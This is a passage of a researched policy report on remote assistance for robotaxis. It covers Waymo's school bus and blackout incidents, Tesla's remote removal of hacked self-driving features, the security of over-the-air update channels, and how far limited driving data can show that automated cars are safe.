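Those numbers support the claim that people aren't secretly driving the fleet. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, which leaves less than 11 seconds of an agent's time for each mile, so the software must be driving nearly all the way. Agents could still give advice often, though. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could advise a car about once every three miles.

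Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, which examined whether the agents' work counted as assistance or driving. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its practice followed the guidelines of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body where Aurora says it led the effort to define remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence that agents keep to their role, but it doesn't establish how often they are right.

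### How far a car travels before a remote command arrives

Latency matters most in remote driving. Suppose someone steps into the road in front of a remotely driven car. The picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the driver, she reacts in one second, and her command takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the brakes. The car keeps going for 1.5 seconds before it begins to slow.

| Speed | Distance before braking, remote driver | Distance before braking, equally quick driver on board |
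|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.3 m | 0.9 m |
| 10 mph | 6.7 m | 4.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 14 m |

The link's delay adds a little over two metres to the distance a car travels before braking at 10 mph, and about seven metres at 50 km/h. With May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres before braking. Tesla's low speed limit is therefore an important safeguard. Tesla was the only one of the seven to tell Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely, but it gave him no latency figure.

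The 250-millisecond delay is for Waymo's agents abroad, who don't drive, so it matters much less. Markey's office cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds, but acknowledges that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. It also treats the longer delay to the Philippines as a safety risk. Waymo replies that distance matters less than network quality, since its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Either way, the extra tenth of a second is short compared with the seconds an agent needs to understand an unfamiliar street.

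An old picture can still mislead an agent if the scene has just changed. The companies say the car checks any advice against current conditions. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident using video from the bus's cameras.

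The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed while it waited for a reply. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

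Waymo's description of the agent's role is accurate but incomplete. The agent didn't steer or accelerate, and the software chose how to drive on. But the car had correctly stopped, and the agent's wrong one-word answer led it to continue and break the law.

The software's ability to reject advice offered little protection here, possibly because of the type of question. When an agent suggests a path, the software can check it against its own view of the road and wait if a cyclist is coming. The Waymo in Austin instead needed to know whether the bus's signals were active. The software had asked because it was unsure, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Shi and colleagues saw a similar risk in letting an assistant mark an area as drivable.

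A more cautious design could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a vehicle that might be a school bus. Waiting a little longer usually does little harm, while wrongly passing a school bus could kill a child. However, the same number of staff would have to handle more calls.

Markey's office cited the case in questioning the companies' assurances, and asked whether the agent held a US driving licence or had seen outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain the error. The NTSB has not said why the agent answered wrongly. Its account is preliminary, and as of early September 2026 it had not published a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

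The problem is wider than one agent's mistake. Austin's school district had counted about two dozen incidents of Waymos passing stopped school buses by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). None involved a collision, and Waymo's chief safety officer maintained that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymos and other cars had met, and how many they had passed. Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025, a month before the agent's wrong answer. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation.

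### When hundreds of cars need help at once

One agent can serve 43 cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment and each call takes 30 seconds, which is an assumption because Waymo gives no precise figure. Seventy agents can handle 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes and the average car about three and a half. If new requests arrive faster than 140 a minute, the queue keeps growing.

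On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. In some cases it also asks a remote agent to confirm that the car may proceed, a precaution from the company's early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledged that a surge in these requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

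Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes ordinary traffic delays and other stops unrelated to dark signals.

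Two minutes is 480 times Waymo's median latency to the Philippines, so the wait for a free agent that evening mattered far more than the speed of the connection.

It's less clear why the queue became so long. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every crossing had required one 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them all in about 50 minutes. This is only a rough check, because Waymo published the figure of 70 agents two months later and its agents also serve other cities. Still, it suggests that something besides the total number of agents contributed to the queue. The requests may have come in a short burst, they may have taken longer than 30 seconds each to answer, or too few of the agents on duty may have been certified to answer them.

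The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises another possibility, that companies lack good systems for ranking and reassigning requests when there are more than their staff can handle. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. An agent who deals with each car separately may free one at the back of a jam while the car in front still waits. Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman took a similar view, calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

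The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe 31 calls from dispatchers to the company's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. One ambulance was blocked by a stopped Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages telling them to avoid the area.

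Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. Most of the 42 incidents the city could identify came in the afternoon and evening, and reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. There had been six incidents the previous Saturday. These records probably understate the disruption, because dispatchers and bus drivers had more urgent work than recording incidents with robotaxis.

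Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, the company said it had introduced a system to prioritise urgent problems. It declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many operators it had per car, although figures it had published two weeks earlier allow a rough estimate. SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo's figure is for stops, and many of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once.

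### When the link fails, and why stopping is not always safe

A broken link affects the three kinds of remote work differently. Remote driving becomes impossible, and a vehicle already moving under a remote driver's commands needs its own way to stop. With remote assistance, the software can still steer and brake, but it must do so without the operator's guidance. A remote monitor loses sight of the vehicle and may not know whether anyone on board needs help.

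The companies design their vehicles to get to safety when remote help is unavailable. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. An Aurora truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Motional's cars move to a safe position and stop, even if the software could have continued. Markey's office takes this behaviour as a sign that the cars depend on remote staff. That conclusion goes too far for ordinary driving and collision avoidance, which need no remote connection. It is fairer for the unusual situations in which the software can stop safely but needs a person's help to continue.

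San Francisco's cars show a gap in these arrangements. A car is supposed to pull over when it loses its link, but a car waiting in a queue for an agent is still connected, so this safeguard isn't triggered. Waymo told the state commission that its cars wait at dark traffic signals until an agent has dealt with their requests. In that situation the agent's advice works as permission, because the car may be unable to leave the intersection without it, even if the car keeps control of its steering and brakes, as Waymo insists.

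Smith thinks this should affect how engineers classify the cars. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a genuine minimal risk condition while it waits for help, he would call it Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he argues that Level 3 is the better label, because the car depends on a person to resolve the situation. He has been urging SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. One practical safeguard would be to limit how long a car can wait before it must leave the lane, if it can do so without help.

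Even a careful stop can put people in danger. A stopped car can hide a pedestrian from other drivers, block a fire engine or strand its passenger in traffic. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct an obstructing robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, the firefighters may have to drive it themselves, which takes them away from the emergency.

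A single event can both cause a surge in requests and cut the link that carries them. The December outage disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More agents would shorten a queue, but they can't answer requests that don't reach them. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the blackout showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

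Waymo has mainly responded by making its cars request less help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations to cross intersections where the traffic lights have lost power. It also alerts staff when such requests suddenly increase. Requiring fewer confirmations should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check that Waymo once considered necessary. San Francisco wants companies to prepare for worse emergencies, such as an earthquake followed by gas fires, in which robotaxis would have to get off evacuation routes quickly.

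## How can a developer withdraw a capability from machines already in use?

A developer can use the same wireless connection that delivers new features and repairs to change what thousands of cars will do on their next trip, whereas a remote operator helps one car at a time. The developer can revoke a capability for one inattentive driver or for a whole fleet.

### From one driver to a whole fleet

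The narrowest measure is to suspend one driver's access, which a developer may do for much longer than UNECE requires. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self Driving Beta* (2022) describes a couple who lost access to an early version of Tesla's supervised system in June 2022. Tesla counted each time the car forced the system off after the driver had seemed inattentive. The writer had three such incidents in 206 days, and the writer's wife had two on one rural drive. After the fifth, Tesla withdrew the system from both for 79 days. It had not told them when each incident happened or why, so they had little chance to correct their behaviour. Tesla also seems to have added the two drivers' incidents together, so a careful driver could lose the system because of a careless one.

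A developer can also change a car's record of purchased functions. Teslas leave the factory with equipment for functions that the buyer may not have paid for, and the record determines which ones work. Tesla routinely edits this record when an owner moves a purchased driving package to a new car. Under Tesla's published transfer terms, the old car then keeps only basic Autopilot. Subscriptions make withdrawal even simpler, because the developer can decline to renew them. Bove (2026) reported in *Customers lament Tesla’s move toward monthly fees for self-driving cars* that Tesla would soon stop selling its self-driving system outright and offer it only for a monthly fee.

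A developer can disable a driving function for every car in one area by redrawing the map of where its software may drive, which narrows the operational design domain. Tesla does this by country, and a robotaxi company can do it by street. Cars already inside the closed area still need a way out, so the order has to distinguish between entering and leaving.

Replacing a software version affects every car that runs it. In spring 2026, some older Teslas had a fault that could leave the rear-view camera image blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver shifted into reverse. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*, the company began sending a corrected version on 11 April. NHTSA (2026) put the number of affected cars at up to 218,868 and expected letters to owners to be mailed on 3 July, 83 days after the update began. The fault had presumably also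 arrived in a software update, since cars built as early as 2017 were running software from 2026. If a developer has no corrected version ready, it can restore an older one or switch the function off.

Grounding a fleet is the broadest measure. A driver whose car loses its automated system can usually still drive home, but a driverless car without its software can't move out of the way. Waymo's suspension during the San Francisco blackout didn't clear the streets at once, so a developer that grounds a fleet also needs a plan for the cars already on the road.

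### The steps, and what can fail at each

Any revocation, broad or narrow, starts with detection. The developer may learn of a problem from a cabin camera, a car's logs, a crash report or a complaint. Some people try to avoid detection. Police in Seoul found that owners who had unlocked Tesla's Full Self-Driving system without permission were trading advice on how to keep the unlocking out of their cars' records, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode*.

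Detection can also flag innocent owners, even when the test is very accurate. If 5,000 cars in a fleet of a million contain an unauthorised device, a test that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other cars would produce 4,950 correct detections and 995 false ones. About one flagged owner in six would be innocent.

The developer must decide how much to withdraw, from whom and for how long. Automating this decision can cut it to seconds, but an error in the rule then affects everyone who matches it. Staff who review each case can consider the circumstances, but may not be able to keep up with thousands of cases. A sensible compromise is to let software impose a short suspension and require a person to approve anything permanent.

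*Delivery* fails when a car is offline, for example in an underground garage. One solution is to give permission that expires. A car might be allowed to use its automated system for seven days after its last contact with the developer. If the developer stops renewing the permission, even a car that never receives the order will lose the function within a week. However, an owner who spends two weeks out of coverage will lose it too, although nothing is wrong. A one-day permission would withdraw the function sooner but inconvenience more people. This design is also weaker against owners who have tampered with the car's software, because that software enforces the deadline.

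Once the order arrives, the car must carry it out at a safe moment. UN Regulation No 156, UNECE's rules on software updates, covers the installation. If installing an update while the car is moving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the installation finishes. If the installation fails, the car must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state.

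Switching off a function that is driving the car at that moment is harder, because it amounts to a takeover request. Waiting until the car has parked avoids this, but leaves the fault active for the rest of the trip. If a fault causes one crash per million kilometres, and 10,000 cars have an average of 100 kilometres left to drive, letting them all finish would lead to about one crash. Switching off immediately is safer only if it causes fewer than one crash per 10,000 cars. Waiting is probably better for most faults, but probably not for one that makes cars ignore red lights.

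Theft recovery is an example of gradual withdrawal. General Motors says its OnStar service can stop a stolen car from restarting, or slow it to idle speed while leaving the brakes and steering working, according to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*.

*Confirmation* requires the car to report that the function is off. Otherwise, the developer knows only that it sent the order. Regulation 156 also requires manufacturers to tell the user about an update beforehand and to report afterwards whether it succeeded. Outsiders have difficulty confirming that a function is off. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국산 테슬라에 허용 안되는 완전자율주행…국내서 ‘몰래 활성화’ 85건 적발* reported that South Korea's privacy law prevents the government from looking up the owners of individual cars, so it can't trace violations itself. The authorities depend largely on Tesla to identify the cars it has dealt with.

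The last step is *appeal*. To contest a removal, an owner needs to know what the developer detected, when, and who can reverse the decision. The couple suspended in 2022 had none of this information about their incidents. Tesla's removals in April 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale with more money at stake.

### Tesla's removals of April 2026

By early 2026, Tesla owners in several countries had bought devices costing about €500 each that switched on the supervised system where Tesla had not enabled it. Many had already paid thousands of euros for the system and waited years for their authorities to approve it. In South Korea, only 2.4% of Teslas could legally use it, according to The Korea Herald's *More Koreans hack their Tesla as cheaper models locked out of self-driving*. A trade agreement exempts US-built cars from some local certification, but most Teslas sold in Korea come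 from China.

On 31 March, Tesla's Korean subsidiary told the government that the software's vulnerability was a cybersecurity threat. On 3 April, the transport ministry asked the police to investigate. Within days, owners in Europe, China, South Korea and Turkey reported that the system had disappeared from their cars. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reported that Tesla had woken cars remotely, detected the hacking devices and left the cars with basic Autopilot.

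Owners saw an in-car message that began, "Your vehicle has detected an unauthorized third-party device." According to Carscoops, Tesla then said it had disabled some driver assistance functions as a safety precaution. In the full text, given in Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026), Tesla also promised a software update, after which some features might return. But owners in China received notices of a permanent ban, even if they had paid for the system. Teslarati reported that Tesla gave no refunds.

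Tesla justified its action by telling owners that the devices broke its terms of service, compromised the car's safety systems and could give attackers a way in. It warned them by email that they would be "100% liable" for any accident while using a device. It reserved the right to refuse warranty repairs whether or not the device had caused the damage. The Dutch authority RDW approved the system the same month, which made the timing awkward for European owners.

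Bartosz Hernas, who owns a 2025 Model Y, has published one of the most detailed complaints, *Tesla remotely disabled the €6,200 FSD feature I had used for months* (Hernas, 2026). He writes that on 8 April Tesla changed his car's settings to show that he had never bought the package, although Tesla's app still listed it as included. He lost a function that stops the car at red lights and stop signs, which he says he had used legally throughout Europe. He says two service centres confirmed that the car was under warranty but refused to restore what he had lost. He has since removed his devices, and the system has become legal where his car is registered, but he still can't use it.

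Nobody appears to have checked Hernas's account independently. He concedes that one of his two devices switched on the system in places where Tesla had not enabled it, although he argues that this modified nothing. His complaint is therefore poor evidence that Tesla's detection was wrong, but better evidence of how far the removal went, since he lost functions he could apparently use without any device.

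Reports of the number of cars affected are unreliable. Teslarati wrote that more than 100,000 owners in China had reportedly installed devices. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles* uses the same number for the cars worldwide from which Tesla removed the system. Hernas puts the number of affected owners at about 800 but does not show how he reached it. The Korean government's count is more precise, but it covers attempts at unauthorised activation, of which 85 had been recorded by 28 April. None of these figures establishes how many cars Tesla disabled.

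After the removal in Korea, police in Seoul booked 80 people and seized 21 devices in October 2026. SlashGear's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* describes them as arrested, but the Korean report says only that police booked them, meaning registered them as suspects. They face up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, roughly $15,000.

BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) reported on 28 August that some banned owners were getting FSD back. BASENOR sells Tesla accessories, and its only source was a post on X from an account that promotes FSD. Tesla had made no statement. If the report is right, the reinstatements could be an amnesty, a correction of mistakes or a software error, so they would not show whether the original bans were justified.

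### Protection or punishment?

The strongest reason for letting a developer act alone is that other road users never agreed to the risk. An authority approves a particular system for particular cars and roads, and that approval no longer limits much if owners can switch the system on anywhere. The developer can also act within days, while the Korean police took about six months to identify 80 suspects. Electrek criticised Tesla's conduct but accepted that the company was entitled to disable the unauthorised use.

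It is harder to say how dangerous that use was. Police in Seoul warned that the system might misread the road or act against the driver's intentions, but the same could happen in a car with official permission. Korea objects that the cars built in China have not passed its safety standards. The system is therefore untested in those cars, which is a good reason to stop it but not evidence that they crash more often.

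The opposing argument concerns property. Carscoops observed that a company can change a car overnight without the registered owner's consent. Hernas compares this with buying a digital book, but objects that a car is a physical thing he owns outright. He asks whether a driver caught speeding once should expect the manufacturer to reduce the car's engine power. Electrek adds that Tesla created the demand for these devices by collecting money for years in markets where it could not deliver the system. It also accuses Tesla of a double standard, because Musk had shared videos by a promoter who was apparently using a device to suppress the attention reminders.

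Considering each part of Tesla's response separately makes much of this disagreement easier to settle. Disabling an unapproved system protects other people on the road. Disabling the red-light function might also protect them for a while, because a developer can't trust any automated function in a modified car until it has checked the car. Once the owner has removed the device and the car has passed a check, that reason no longer applies, and a permanent ban serves mainly to punish and deter. Keeping the owner's money or refusing a repair unrelated to the device doesn't make the roads safer.

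Owners can challenge these decisions in court or in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. Dobin, a US customer, went to arbitration after Tesla made access to the system depend on a "safety score", a rating of his driving. ITC.ua (2025) reported that Tesla's US sales contract requires buyers to use arbitration and that Dobin waited almost a year for a hearing. He won, and according to Electrek, the arbitrator refused to consider the description of the safety score because it was not part of the contract.

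Dobin was a lawyer with years of arbitration experience, so an ordinary owner would find the same route harder and more expensive. His victory helps owners only against conditions that a developer adds after the sale, and a developer can avoid this by writing a broad right of revocation into the contract. In South Korea, a court rejected a claim by owners who could not use the system they had paid for.

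European owners may have another way to challenge the removal of a function if software alone made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company that is allowed to make such decisions under a contract must let the person contest them and have a human reconsider them. An owner would have to persuade a court that losing a paid function in a car is significant enough. Even then, the human reviewer could be an employee of the same company.

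Independent review need not slow down an urgent removal. The developer could disable the function at once, then give the owner its evidence and a date by which an outside reviewer will confirm or reverse the decision. Banks and public authorities already freeze accounts or licences before hearing objections. The developer would pay for the review, and would have to disclose enough about its detection methods for the owner to respond, but not so much that others learn to evade them.

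### Who else could use the channel?

A channel that lets a developer disable a car might also let a criminal or a hostile government disable it. UNECE addresses this risk mainly through UN Regulations 155, on cybersecurity, and 156, on software updates. Both took effect in 2021, and the European Union has applied them to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024.

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a management system for finding, assessing and reducing the risk of attack throughout a vehicle's life. An authority certifies this system for up to three years. The manufacturer must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has dealt with the relevant threats. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through the manufacturer's servers and abuse of access by its own staff. After approval, the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority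 at least once a year.

Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, keep records of the software in each vehicle type and check whether a change affects anything the authority approved. The regulation defines updates to include changes to configuration settings, so it may cover a removal like the one Hernas describes. But it deals with whether the manufacturer changes a vehicle safely, and gives the owner no way to argue that the manufacturer should not have made the change.

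Digital signatures are the usual protection against forged updates. The developer signs each update with a secret key, and the car checks the signature before installing the update. An outsider who intercepts the connection can't produce a valid signature without the key. But signatures don't protect the car against the developer, a dishonest employee with access to the key, or a government that can compel the developer to use it.

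At a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said of the company's cars, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Senator Markey nevertheless saw "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities" in the use of remote workers overseas.

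Peña's assurance covers only live steering and braking from outside the car. It doesn't cover false advice, which can be enough to move a stopped car, as in the school bus incident in Austin, or a malicious update, which could change how the car drives without anyone steering it. Tesla can't make the same claim about its robotaxis, because its own operators can drive them at low speed.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere, to find out what their manufacturers could access remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, but that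 Yutong could access its bus through a mobile connection, using a Romanian SIM card, for updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

Ruter didn't report that Yutong or the testers had ever stopped a bus remotely. Yutong says remote shutdown is technically impossible, according to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. The bus may well have no stop command today, but Yutong could add one later if it can replace the software that manages the battery. The lack of a command is therefore reassuring only if someone other than Yutong checks the updates.

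Ruter is building that check. The Yutong bus has a single connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so the bus is easy to isolate. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect an update before it reaches the bus. The company warns that this will become harder as buses gain driver assistance and their systems become more closely connected. A hostile change may also be hard to find in a large piece of software, and delaying updates holds up urgent repairs.

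The problem extends beyond Chinese vehicles. *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* (Thubron, 2025) reports that Jeppe Gaard of Movia, which runs public transport around Copenhagen, said any electric bus or car with online access to its software can in principle be deactivated remotely. Movia then commissioned an audit from the consultancy EY comparing Chinese and European buses. EY found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Asian manufacturers had generally lower standards, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). EY recommended more openness about remote access, rapid reporting of incidents and a way to disconnect functions, for example by removing a bus's SIM card.

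Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, argue that removing a SIM card does not solve the security problem. Removal immediately closes one route into the machine, but it also blocks security fixes and any legitimate command to disable a faulty function. It is more useful as an emergency measure than as a permanent one.

In August 2026 Norway proposed restricting purchases of public buses from countries with which it has no formal security agreement, including China. Despite the apparent conflict, the proposal and EY's findings address different risks. An audit can establish how well a manufacturer protects its buses against outsiders, but not what the manufacturer would do if its own government ordered it to disable them. Movia estimated that doing without Chinese electric buses would raise its costs by 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

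## What can continuous data collection show about safety?

A developer can withdraw a dangerous function only after learning that it is dangerous. Police records are slow and incomplete, so developers rely mostly on data from the cars. They also use this data to persuade regulators that a system is safe enough to stay on the road. This is harder, because one recording can reveal a fault, but it takes a great deal of driving to show that faults are rare.

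### What the cars record and send

An automated car produces more video and sensor data than its developer could transmit or store. The car soon overwrites most of this data and uploads a recording only when an event triggers an upload.

| Data | Typical trigger | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | An airbag fires or the speed changes abruptly | How often people come to harm | Few events, and light impacts may leave no trace |
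| Interventions | The driver brakes, steers or switches the system off | Where the driver and the software disagreed | Some drivers intervene only because they are impatient |
| Near misses | Emergency braking, a swerve or a very small gap | Dangerous situations that ended well | Software that fails to detect a cyclist may also fail to register the near miss |
| Driver attention | The driver looks away or ignores a warning | Whether supervision works | The camera sees eyes, not thoughts |
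| Software version | The car attaches it to every record | Which version behaved badly | Each new version has little driving behind it |

Developers also write triggers to find material for training their software. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, said his team had written 221, for example to find moments when the camera and radar readings didn't match. Footage selected this way helps find faults but can't show how common they are, because it leaves out uneventful driving. To estimate a rate, the developer must also record how far every car drove, on what roads and with which software.

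Tesla's rule for detecting crashes is the best documented. *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, an article on the Tesla fan site Tesla Mag, says the company counts a collision when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. No car can brake that hard, so emergency stops don't count as collisions. The rule also captures many crashes that nobody reports to the police. Tesla cites estimates by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage.

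The speed rule is much less reliable at detecting collisions with people outside the car. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 30 km/h, the car slows by only a little over 1 km/h. It would have to be travelling at about 200 km/h for the impact alone to reach the threshold. Tesla's count could therefore omit a serious injury to a pedestrian or cyclist unless an airbag or another sensor responds. This is a considerable gap in the Netherlands, which has so many bicycles.

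The developer normally holds the raw data, while the authority receives reports based on it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says it monitors Tesla's supervised system almost in real time (TecStudio, *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla*, 2026), and Tesla must also report every month. It isn't clear how much of the underlying data RDW can inspect. An authority that sees only the events a developer has selected can check the developer's calculations, but not whether the developer left out relevant events.

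### How a measurement enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 2020 the US standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of driverless cars and other autonomous products. It asks developers to link the claims in a safety case to *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence that the linked claim is false.

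Suppose a developer claims its cars detect pedestrians at night early enough to stop. It could count late detections per 10,000 kilometres of night driving and set a limit of one. If the cars record three, the claim has failed even if nobody was hurt. The developer then has to find the cause, and may have to stop night driving until it repairs the fault. Total distance driven could not serve as such an indicator, because it can keep rising while the cars become more dangerous.

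Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence for European regulators, includes figures that could serve as indicators. It covers 513 million lane changes by Tesla's system in North America. In the seven seconds before a lane change, drivers had received some attention warning in 2.5% of cases and a request to look at the road in 0.6%. Tesla takes this as a sign that drivers were highly attentive.

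These small percentages represent about 12.8 million and 3.1 million lane changes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happened after them, and on a limit that Tesla would ideally have set before seeing the results. The figures also depend on the driver monitoring, because a driver who fools the camera gets no warning and so appears attentive.

### What 24 million uneventful kilometres can show

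The most prominent European safety figure comes from RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which reports that by mid-June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands using the system "without any relevant incidents".

Even if no incidents occurred in that distance, the true rate may not be zero. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *d* kilometres is e^(−*rd*). The usual upper limit on the true rate is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that limit is about 3/*d*, which for 24 million kilometres is one incident per 8 million kilometres.

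Deaths are far rarer than that. The Netherlands had 675 road deaths in 2024 over roughly 140 billion vehicle-kilometres, or 4.8 per billion, according to Vasquez in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report*. At that rate, 24 million kilometres would produce about 0.12 deaths on average. Even a system with ten times that death rate would have nearly a one-in-three chance of causing no deaths over the same distance.

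A system's cars would need to drive 600 million kilometres without a death to show, with the same confidence, that the system causes fewer than 5 deaths per billion kilometres. This test would reject many good systems, since even one twice as safe as the benchmark would have only a 22% chance of passing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated the equivalent distance for the United States as 275 million miles.

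The benchmark is uncertain. The 675 deaths include cyclists who died in crashes without a car, so the rate of 4.8 is probably too high for a fair comparison with cars. Vasquez also calculates a rate for car occupants alone, about 1.6 per billion, but that leaves out the people cars run over. Using the lower rate would raise the required distance to nearly 2 billion kilometres.

A larger problem is that RDW doesn't define "relevant". Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) described the record as free of "serious" incidents. In the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary transcript *Vragenuur*, infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans says there were no "noteworthy" ones. In November, according to Autoblog.nl's *We hebben goed nieuws over Tesla. Dat mag ook wel eens!*, RDW told the broadcaster BNR that there had been no relevant incidents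 in which it had to step in. If "relevant" means that RDW had to step in, the claim depends as much on RDW's decisions about when to do so as on how the cars behaved.

Tesla's own figures show three collisions between 10 April and 5 June, as Alvarez (2026) reported in *Netherlands* a week before RDW's statement. The limit of one per 8 million kilometres therefore applies to an undefined class of events that excludes at least some crashes. RDW may have had good reasons to exclude these three, because even a minor bump can meet Tesla's threshold for a collision, but neither RDW nor Tesla has published how severe they were.

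NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) noted in December that RDW's latest statement did not include the distance driven or the number of driver interventions. Without the distance, nobody can calculate even an upper limit.

### A crash record that driver and software share

A supervised car's crash record measures the driver and the software together. Because attentive drivers can make up for poor software, two systems with the same crash rate could perform very differently if nobody supervised them.

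Regulators could separate the driver's contribution to safety from the software's by examining the driver's interventions. The developer could replay the recording of each intervention in a simulator and estimate what the car would have done without the driver. This estimate is less certain than a crash count because it depends on how other road users would have reacted, but there are many more interventions than crashes to study.

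Supervised and manual driving are also hard to compare because drivers choose when to use the system. They may switch it on for an easy motorway journey and drive themselves through a snowstorm. A fair comparison therefore needs similar roads, weather, cars and drivers.

Tesla's Dutch figures show how much road type alone affects a safety comparison. The company advertised 3.5 times fewer collisions with its system than in manually driven Teslas, but about 70% of the system's kilometres were on highways, compared with 51% of the manual ones. The table shows how many collisions manual drivers would have had over the system's distance on each kind of road, based on the distances and collisions that Alvarez and Vasquez report.

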